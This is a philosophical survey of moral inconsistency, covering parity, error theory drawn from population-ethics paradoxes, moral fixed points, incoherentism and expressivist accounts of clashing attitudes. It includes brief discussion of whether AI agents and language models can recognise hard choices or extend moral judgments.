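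The choice of careers shows why this principle matters. Suppose we set the standard for a good career so that law meets it only at the higher salary. Philosophy is then either good or not good. If it is good, it is better than law at the original salary. If it isn't, law at the higher salary is better than philosophy. Either way, one of the judgments that led to parity is false.

Risberg and Carlsson defend incomparability against these arguments. A defender of parity could reject the principle and say that a career can count as good because of one outstanding quality without being better than every career that just misses the standard. This is coherent, but the principle sounds so obvious that rejecting it is a real drawback.

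#### Whose commitment counts?

Even if parity exists, Chang's account of commitment works better for careers than for many moral problems. Suppose Alice and Bob both need the only available kidney and their claims are on a par. If the doctor commits herself to helping the young, she may have a reason to choose Alice, who is younger. But Bob could reasonably ask why her commitment should count against him. Many people would think it fairer to flip a coin.

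Parity also removes a contradiction rather than keeping it. If the doctor who ranked her three patients in a circle decides that they are all on a par, she becomes consistent only by withdrawing all three judgments.

#### Can a machine recognise a hard choice?

Chang wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices and ask a person to make them. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that AI agents built to optimise several objectives at once can't identify incommensurable options, and that keeping a human in the loop is often not enough.

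If designers combine an agent's objectives into one score, any two options score either equally or unequally, so the score can't represent options that are on a par. If they keep the objectives separate, the agent can discard options that are worse in every respect, but it can't tell whether the remaining options are on a par or one is better overall. The agent could try many reasonable weightings and alert a person when different weightings favor different options. That would help, though the differences might come from the designers' uncertainty about the weights rather than from parity.

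### Filling gaps in moral knowledge

If truths about value don't fit together, it may also be hard to work out new ones from those we already have. Queloz contrasts this with an example from Nicholas Rescher in which the facts do fit together. A grid of three rows and three columns contains exactly one x, which isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the middle square of the right-hand column. From these facts we can work out, without being told, that the x isn't in the right-hand column at all.

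Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that language models could benefit from connections like these. Because true statements support one another and falsehoods tend not to, a model might fill gaps and correct errors in the text it learns from. Queloz thinks this is a reasonable hope for geography but not for ethics. If one source puts Paris west of Prague and another puts it east, at least one is wrong. But honesty can favour an act that kindness opposes without either consideration being mistaken. A model that removed one of them for consistency would learn a distorted picture of morality.

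Researchers have built a model called Kaleido that shows such conflicts. Given a situation, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, it generates a hundred considerations and filters out the irrelevant ones. It then estimates whether each remaining consideration supports or opposes the act. Queloz thinks this can remind people of things they have overlooked. But he argues that a consideration's statistical relevance to a type of situation differs from its importance to a particular person, who has to judge that importance herself. Even if she follows a model's advice, she is still the one who decides to follow it.

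His claim that moral truths may be inconsistent is harder to defend. In his examples, a person ought to do something in light of one value and ought not to do it in light of another. These claims are compatible, just as a house can be a good buy for its price and a bad one for its location. If he means that the same claim can be true and false without qualification, he needs a paraconsistent logic to stop every other moral claim from following. His argument about language models would still work if moral truths were consistent but too loosely connected for anyone to infer many of them from the rest.

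Even that is open to doubt, because pluralists believe that people have reasons for ranking one value above another. Suppose a doctor puts honesty before kindness because her patient needs the truth to choose a treatment. The same reason applies to the next patient who faces such a choice. A person or a model could therefore extend moral judgments from familiar cases to similar ones, as judges do with precedents, without a complete system of ethics. A 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, which Queloz cites, found that people rated a language model's moral advice as more thoughtful and more correct than a professional ethicist's. These ratings suggest that a model can apply what it has learned to particular problems in a way people find convincing, though they don't show that the advice was right.

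Queloz also argues that our values come from many different traditions, so it would be surprising if they formed a neat system. This explains well why people's moral beliefs conflict, but it doesn't show that moral truths conflict unless those traditions created the truths as well as the beliefs. If moral beliefs are more like the surveyors' reports, we should expect many traditions to produce conflicting beliefs even if the truths are consistent.

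## Does an irremovable contradiction show that no moral claim is true?

At the end of *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick described a contradiction he didn't know how to remove. He found rational egoism and classical utilitarianism equally self-evident. According to rational egoism, each person ought to do what is best for herself. According to classical utilitarianism, she ought to do what is best for everyone. Suppose a passenger could save two small children by giving up her place in a lifeboat. She ought to keep it according to egoism, but give it up according to utilitarianism. Sidgwick feared that unless somebody could overcome this contradiction, "the whole system must fall to the ground".

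A contradiction normally shows only that at least one of the claims involved is false. It would show that no moral claim is true only if the problem with those claims extended to all the others.

Sidgwick's principles conflict only if virtue sometimes goes unrewarded. If God rewarded the passenger after death, giving up her place could satisfy both principles. Arrhenius's five conditions on populations are a better starting point, because no circumstances could make them all true. Cowie uses them in *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory* to build a modern version of Sidgwick's worry.

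### From one contradiction to every moral claim

Error theorists hold that moral judgments are meant to state truths but that none of them is true. Most argue from metaphysics. Richard Joyce argues that moral judgments presuppose reasons for action that apply to people regardless of what they want, and that no such reasons exist. Jonas Olson denies that there are reasons that can't be described in non-normative terms, and admits that his argument won't persuade people who don't already share his metaphysics. Bart Streumer extends error theory to judgments about what people ought to believe, and concludes that nobody can believe his theory.

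Cowie hopes to avoid these difficulties by arguing from moral principles alone:

1. If Arrhenius's five conditions aren't all true, no moral claim is true.
2. They aren't all true, because they are inconsistent.
3. So no moral claim is true. (From 1 and 2)
4. People who make moral judgments are trying to state moral truths.
5. So everyone who makes a moral judgment is mistaken. (From 3 and 4)

The argument depends mostly on line 1, though a dialetheist could question line 2, and line 4 is controversial too. An astronomer who discovers that five measurements of a star can't all be right doesn't conclude that no measurement has ever been right. Cowie considers three reasons for thinking morality is different.

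#### Certainty

Cowie thinks some of Arrhenius's conditions seem as certain in ethics as 1 + 1 = 2 does in arithmetic. If a trustworthy mathematician convinced you that you don't know that 1 + 1 = 2, you would probably begin to doubt the rest of your arithmetic. Similarly, if one of these conditions is false, perhaps people have no moral knowledge at all.

Cowie rejects this route because it leads to the conclusion that people have no moral knowledge, and that might be so even if there are moral truths. Similarly, a judge who can no longer trust any witness may not know who committed the crime, even though somebody did.

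The comparison with arithmetic is also doubtful, because someone who learned that Non-Elitism was false could remain quite sure that it is wrong to torture people for fun. But scepticism is a more modest conclusion than error theory. Cowie (2025), in *A New Case for Moral Skepticism*, argues that the paradoxes of population ethics support scepticism about all claims of good and bad, and he tentatively sketches how to extend this to the rest of morality.

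#### Explanation

Perhaps basic moral truths explain the others, so that a contradiction among the basic ones undermines the rest. Cowie replies that Arrhenius's conditions are poor candidates for basic truths. The principle that people ought to maximise happiness could explain why many particular acts are right or wrong, but General Non-Extreme Priority explains very little.

Even if people based their morality on the five conditions, the contradiction would show only that they had the wrong explanation. Doctors once wrongly blamed many diseases on an imbalance of bodily fluids, but their patients really were ill. Cowie accepts that we should respond to a mistaken explanation by revising our moral views, not by abandoning them all.

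#### Meaning

Cowie's preferred argument is based on the meaning of moral words. Suppose a mathematician defines a "lucky pair" as two numbers that add up to both 4 and 5. No pair is lucky, so anyone who calls 2 and 2 a lucky pair is mistaken. The contradiction makes every claim that a pair is lucky false because it is part of what "lucky" means.

Goodness might be like this if all five of Arrhenius's conditions are conceptual truths, which are claims that are true because of the concepts they contain, such as "bachelors are unmarried". The concept of goodness would then contain a contradiction, and nothing could be better than anything else. The argument therefore depends on whether the conditions are part of what "better" means or only beliefs about what is better.

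### Moral fixed points

Cowie uses a theory from Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014) to show that moral principles can be conceptual truths. They proposed it in *The moral fixed points* to defend moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. They argue that anything we could call a morality must include certain moral claims. One is that it is wrong to humiliate others simply for pleasure, where "wrong" means that something counts against the act, even if other considerations could outweigh it. Another is that there is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is easy and requires very little sacrifice.

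They give four signs that a claim is a fixed point. The claim is necessarily true if it is true at all. Someone who rejects it has probably failed to use the moral concept involved. Denying it baffles people who understand that concept. People could know the claim just by understanding the concepts it contains.

Cowie argues that Egalitarian Dominance fits this description as well as any of Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's examples. It is hard to see how someone could understand "better" and deny that, other things being equal, a population is better if everyone in it is better off. Non-Elitism is harder to grasp, but Cowie thinks this is only because of how it is worded. "It is wrong to kill many innocent people to satisfy a mild desire" would look just as hard to grasp if it were written with variables for the killer, the victims and the strength of the desire.

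#### Are the fixed points conceptual truths?

In *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, Evers and Streumer (2016) deny that the fixed points are conceptual truths as they stand. They compare the fixed points to a Christian's claim that God rewards benevolence. That claim may be central to Christianity, but it can't be true by definition, because God may not exist. At most, it is a conceptual truth that if God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence. Similarly, it may be a conceptual truth that if anything is wrong, killing people for recreation is wrong. An error theorist can accept this and still think that nothing is wrong.

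A defender could answer that wrongness, unlike God's existence, requires no further fact about the world, only acts such as recreational killing and the concept of wrongness. Evers and Streumer reply with an imaginary "anti-moralist". He has a concept, "wrong-anti", which he uses to guide his actions and blame as we use "wrong", and he holds that it is wrong-anti to stop people from killing for recreation. If a concept and some ordinary facts are enough to make our claim true, they seem to be enough to make his true too.

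Cowie can accept the conditional version of the fixed points, because his argument still works:

1. If anything is better than anything else, Arrhenius's first condition is true.
2. The same holds for each of the other four conditions.
3. The five conditions can't all be true.
4. So nothing is better than anything else. (From 1, 2 and 3)

Others have objected that people who fully understand moral words still deny some of the supposed fixed points. Error theorists deny all of them. Christos Kyriacou suggested that error theorists may have an intellectual vice that keeps them from seeing these truths. Ingram answered that this charge is unlikely to be made strong enough to save the fixed-points theory.

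Cowie's own answer is that people who understand a concept are only in a position to recognise the truths it contains. They may still miss them, perhaps because they believe a bad theory or follow an untrustworthy guru. But this answer makes it harder to test whether a claim is a conceptual truth. Cowie admits that the four signs have a similar weakness. For example, discoveries in physics also baffle people, so bafflement is a sign of a conceptual truth only if it comes from a failure to understand the concept. We can't know that it does unless we have already decided whether the claim is a conceptual truth.

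#### Could all five conditions be fixed points?

Someone who accepts Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's theory still has good reasons to resist Cowie's use of it. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau require a moral system to be consistent and to include a "sufficiently wide range" of the fixed points, not every plausible candidate. They also allow that their list may contain mistakes. So if five candidates turn out to be inconsistent, the natural conclusion is that at least one of them doesn't belong on the list.

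They also restrict the fixed points to beings like us in worlds like ours. Arrhenius's theorem rests on the much broader assumption that a population of any finite size could exist at any level of welfare. Someone could therefore accept each of the theorem's conditions as a fixed point for populations possible in a world like ours, without accepting everything the theorem requires.

Huemer's view conflicts with Weak Quality Addition. His critics think he is wrong about which populations are better, but they don't accuse him of misunderstanding the word "better". This is further evidence that the five conditions are not all part of the word's meaning.

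### Can a word survive a broken definition?

Even if all five conditions were part of the concept of goodness, it might not follow that every claim about goodness is untrue. An anonymous reviewer of Cowie's paper imagined a country where the concept of a king includes appointment by God. If the concept of God contained a contradiction, "The king has imposed a new tax on imports" could apparently still be true.

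Cowie replies that a speaker can refer to someone successfully while saying something false. At a party, a guest may refer to a man as "the man drinking the martini" when he is actually drinking water. But this example doesn't show that the claim about the tax is false, and the merchants would still have to pay.

Moral words could survive the loss of a principle, as long as enough of their use remained. Many people once thought that being indivisible was part of what "atom" meant. When physicists learned to split atoms, they gave up that principle, but they didn't conclude that all earlier claims about atoms had been false. Mathematicians likewise kept talking about sets after Russell's paradox.

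Cowie's argument also has a limited range. Arrhenius's conditions concern which populations are better, so at most they show that the concept of goodness is defective. Cowie concedes that he may have established an error theory only about goodness, though he says that would still be significant. He thinks it would be hard to confine the problem to goodness, because even philosophers who don't judge actions only by their outcomes give goodness an important place in morality. He also cites Arrhenius's work on restating the conditions as claims about what people ought to do. But to extend the error theory to all of morality this way, he would have to show that the restated conditions are part of what "ought" means.

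### Is it worse to deny one principle or all of them?

The obvious way to avoid error theory is to deny one of the five conditions. Cowie objects that none stands out as the one to give up, and that a rational person who understands them may be unable to deny any. He asks whether denying Egalitarian Dominance is less counterintuitive than concluding that there are no truths about goodness.

Cowie considers two other responses. The first is pluralism, the view that several consistent theories of goodness are equally good, though each gives up a different condition. He finds pluralism reasonable when everyone accepts the same core principles, which are consistent but leave some questions open, and can develop them in different ways. Here, though, each theory has to reject part of the core.

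The other is to replace goodness with a new concept, goodness*, defined so that only a consistent set of principles applies to it. Cowie admits that he can't say clearly what is wrong with this proposal, but points out that it leaves his error theory about goodness itself in place. That may matter less if goodness* did nearly everything that people wanted from goodness, since they would then lose little by changing concepts.

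In *Why Moral Paradoxes Support Error Theory* (2023), Cowie makes a more modest case. He accepts that if error theory is right, it isn't true that the Holocaust was morally problematic, and that this is a troubling consequence. But he argues that the alternatives are nearly as bad, because anyone who accepts moral truths must accept some very counterintuitive ones. His examples include population ethics and the trolley problem. The principle that best fits people's judgments about trolley cases may rest on a technical distinction that doesn't seem morally important, and a principle without that distinction gives verdicts that most people reject.

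Cowie also thinks error theory is less shocking than it sounds. An error theorist who denies that the Holocaust was morally wrong isn't saying that it was morally acceptable, since she thinks nothing has either property. Someone who doesn't believe in spiritual purity can similarly deny that a river is spiritually pure without calling it impure.

In *An Erroneous Argument for Error Theory*, Kahn replies to this later paper, first by arguing that Cowie exaggerates how much a person gives up by denying a condition. Egalitarian Dominance is a claim about all equal populations of the same size, so a person can deny it by accepting just one exception. She doesn't have to say that making everyone better off never improves a population.

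Kahn also argues that an error theorist has to reject any plausible moral claim that a realist must reject, because she rejects all moral claims. A realist who gives up one of Arrhenius's conditions may keep the other four, along with the claim that the Holocaust was wrong, but the error theorist must reject these too.

Cowie replies that realists must also *accept* troubling claims, which error theorists can avoid. Kahn answers that if a realist has to accept that pushing a man in front of a trolley is permissible, an error theorist has to accept that pushing him isn't impermissible. These may not be equally troubling, since the error theorist isn't giving anyone permission to push. But she also has to deny that any atrocity is impermissible, so it is hard to see how her commitments could be less troubling overall than the realist's. Kahn leaves open whether error theory has other advantages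 that outweigh this.

### Do moral words mean anything definite?

Cowie looks for a contradiction in the principles people accept, while Don Loeb suspects there is one in what they use moral words to do. Loeb calls his view moral incoherentism, and Sayre-McCord describes it in *Moral Semantics and Empirical Enquiry*.

Cognitivists think that moral claims express beliefs, which can be true or false, while non-cognitivists think that these claims express something else, such as approval. Loeb complains that neither side has systematically studied how ordinary people talk. He guesses that such a study would find that no coherent account fits. Some people may even use moral words in a way that commits them to saying both that there are objective moral facts and that there are none. For example, a student might insist that morality is only a matter of opinion, but also that slavery would be wrong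 even if everyone approved of it. Loeb concludes that if moral language as a whole is like this, people who use it aren't talking about anything.

Removing the contradictions from people's moral principles wouldn't solve this problem, because the student's contradiction is about what kind of thing morality is. Her views about slavery, lying and population size may already be consistent.

Sayre-McCord distinguishes two versions of Loeb's view. Moral words might express an incoherent concept, like "round square", in which case nothing is right or wrong. This is a kind of error theory. Or they might express no concept at all, so that "lying is wrong" isn't really a claim and can't be false.

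In *Meta-ethical variability, incoherence, and error*, Gill discusses the possibility that ordinary moral language contains both cognitivist and non-cognitivist elements, neither more fundamental than the other. His view is milder than Loeb's because he thinks morality can be mixed in this way and still be partly coherent. For example, a person might use "wrong" to state what she takes to be a fact about broken promises, and also to express disgust at what her neighbours eat. She would contradict herself only if she combined the two uses, so any incoherence could be confined to the few conversations in which she did.

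Sayre-McCord objects to Loeb's focus on how ordinary people use words. Suppose you wonder whether there is an all-powerful creator, and a survey shows that by "God exists" most people now mean only that there is love and mystery in the world. You would have to reword your question, but the survey wouldn't answer it. Likewise, even if many people use "wrong" incoherently, someone who uses it coherently can still ask whether lying is wrong. Loeb's evidence might show only that fewer people engage in genuine moral thought than we assumed.

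Sayre-McCord argues that this doesn't let philosophers ignore people whose language doesn't fit their theory, because philosophers on different sides largely agree about the central cases of moral thought, and their theories still have to explain those cases. He also accepts that research on those cases might support a version of Loeb's view.

If Loeb were right, his conclusion would apply to every moral claim, unlike Arrhenius's theorem, because every moral claim uses moral words. But he needs evidence that the confusion extends to nearly everyone and nearly every moral conversation, and he offers only a guess that research would find this.

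### What inconsistency means on different views of morality

#### Realism

For a realist, moral commitments are like the surveyors' reports. She may never find out which of five inconsistent commitments are false, but her ignorance wouldn't make all her other moral claims false. Inferring error theory from the inconsistency would require a further argument, such as Cowie's about concepts.

#### Truths that depend on attitudes

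Other philosophers think that moral truths depend on people's attitudes. Suppose that what is right or good for a person is whatever follows from her commitments. If those commitments are inconsistent, every moral claim is true for her, because in classical logic a contradiction entails every claim.

One way to avoid this is to count a claim as true for her only if it is an inevitable consequence of her commitments, meaning that it follows from every maximal consistent subset of them. Suppose she accepts the three premises of the mere addition argument, thinks World A is better than World Z, and believes that torturing people for fun is wrong. There are four maximal consistent subsets, each leaving out one of the four commitments about populations. One subset implies that Z is better than A, and the other three include the claim that A is better than Z. So neither claim is true for her, and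 the question of which world is better has no answer. But all four subsets include the claim that torturing people for fun is wrong, so that claim remains true.

A contradiction would affect more of her morality if many other commitments depended on the ones in conflict. If she thought torture was wrong only because of one of those four commitments, the subset without that commitment wouldn't imply that torture is wrong.

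Some theories make moral truth depend on more than one person's attitudes. If a moral truth is something that all ideal reasoners would agree on, as Smith once argued, a single permanent dispute among them leaves one question without an answer. To conclude that there are no moral truths, an error theorist would have to show that ideal reasoners would not agree on any moral claim.

#### Expressivism

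Expressivists think a moral claim expresses an attitude other than belief, such as disapproval or a plan. They have to explain what makes two such attitudes inconsistent. Two beliefs are inconsistent if they can't both be true, but disapproval doesn't describe the world, so it can't be inconsistent in quite the same way.

Expressivists therefore reverse the usual order of explanation. A realist says "murder is wrong" and "murder is not wrong" are inconsistent because they can't both be true. According to Baker and Woods, in *How Expressivists Can and Should Explain Inconsistency*, an expressivist should say the sentences can't both be true because they are inconsistent, and are inconsistent because the attitudes they express clash.

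Mark Schroeder has objected that the only clear examples of clashing attitudes are attitudes of the same kind with contradictory contents, such as believing that a prisoner escaped and believing that he didn't. Baker and Woods reply that other kinds of clash are common. The table gives some examples based on theirs.

| Attitudes | Do their contents contradict each other? | Do the attitudes clash? |
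|---|---|---|
| Believing that the prisoner escaped, and believing that he did not | Yes | Yes |
| Fearing that the prisoner escaped, and fearing that he did not | Yes | No |
| Being 60 per cent confident that he escaped and 40 per cent confident that he did not | Yes | No |
| Being 60 per cent confident that he escaped and 50 per cent confident that he did not | Yes | Yes |
| Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea | No | Yes |

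The third and fourth rows are about the same two possibilities, so the contents alone can't explain why only the attitudes in the fourth row clash. Baker and Woods suggest two explanations of such clashes without choosing between them. One is that it may be hard to make sense of someone with these attitudes. If her preferences go in a circle, for example, there may be no drink she wants most. The other is that the attitudes may be unable to serve their purpose, as circular preferences can't guide a choice.

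Critics also object that clashes like these aren't logical contradictions. Baker and Woods answer that realists face a similar problem. "This is water" and "this is not H<sub>2</sub>O" can't both be true, but only someone who knows some chemistry can see that. "This is water" and "this is not water" are logically inconsistent because of their form and the meaning of "not". In the same way, an expressivist can use the form of moral sentences to tell logical contradictions from other clashes.

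This defends one strategy, not a complete expressivist theory of moral language. If it works, an inconsistent morality is a set of clashing attitudes, and that doesn't imply that all of a person's moral attitudes are defective. Similarly, someone whose preferences between tea, coffee and water go in a circle can still prefer all three to vinegar. Cowie's argument also has no force against expressivists, who would reject its fourth line, that people who make moral judgments are trying to state moral truths.

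How much inconsistency an expressivist finds in human morality depends on which attitude she thinks moral judgments express. Philosophers disagree about whether it is inconsistent to want both something and its opposite, but a person who plans to do two things she believes are incompatible clearly has a conflict to resolve. If moral judgments are like desires, someone who thinks she ought to keep each of two conflicting promises may be no more inconsistent than Williams's man who wants to spend August in both Rome and Oslo. If they are like plans, the promiser is more like someone who has booked both trips and has to resolve the conflict.
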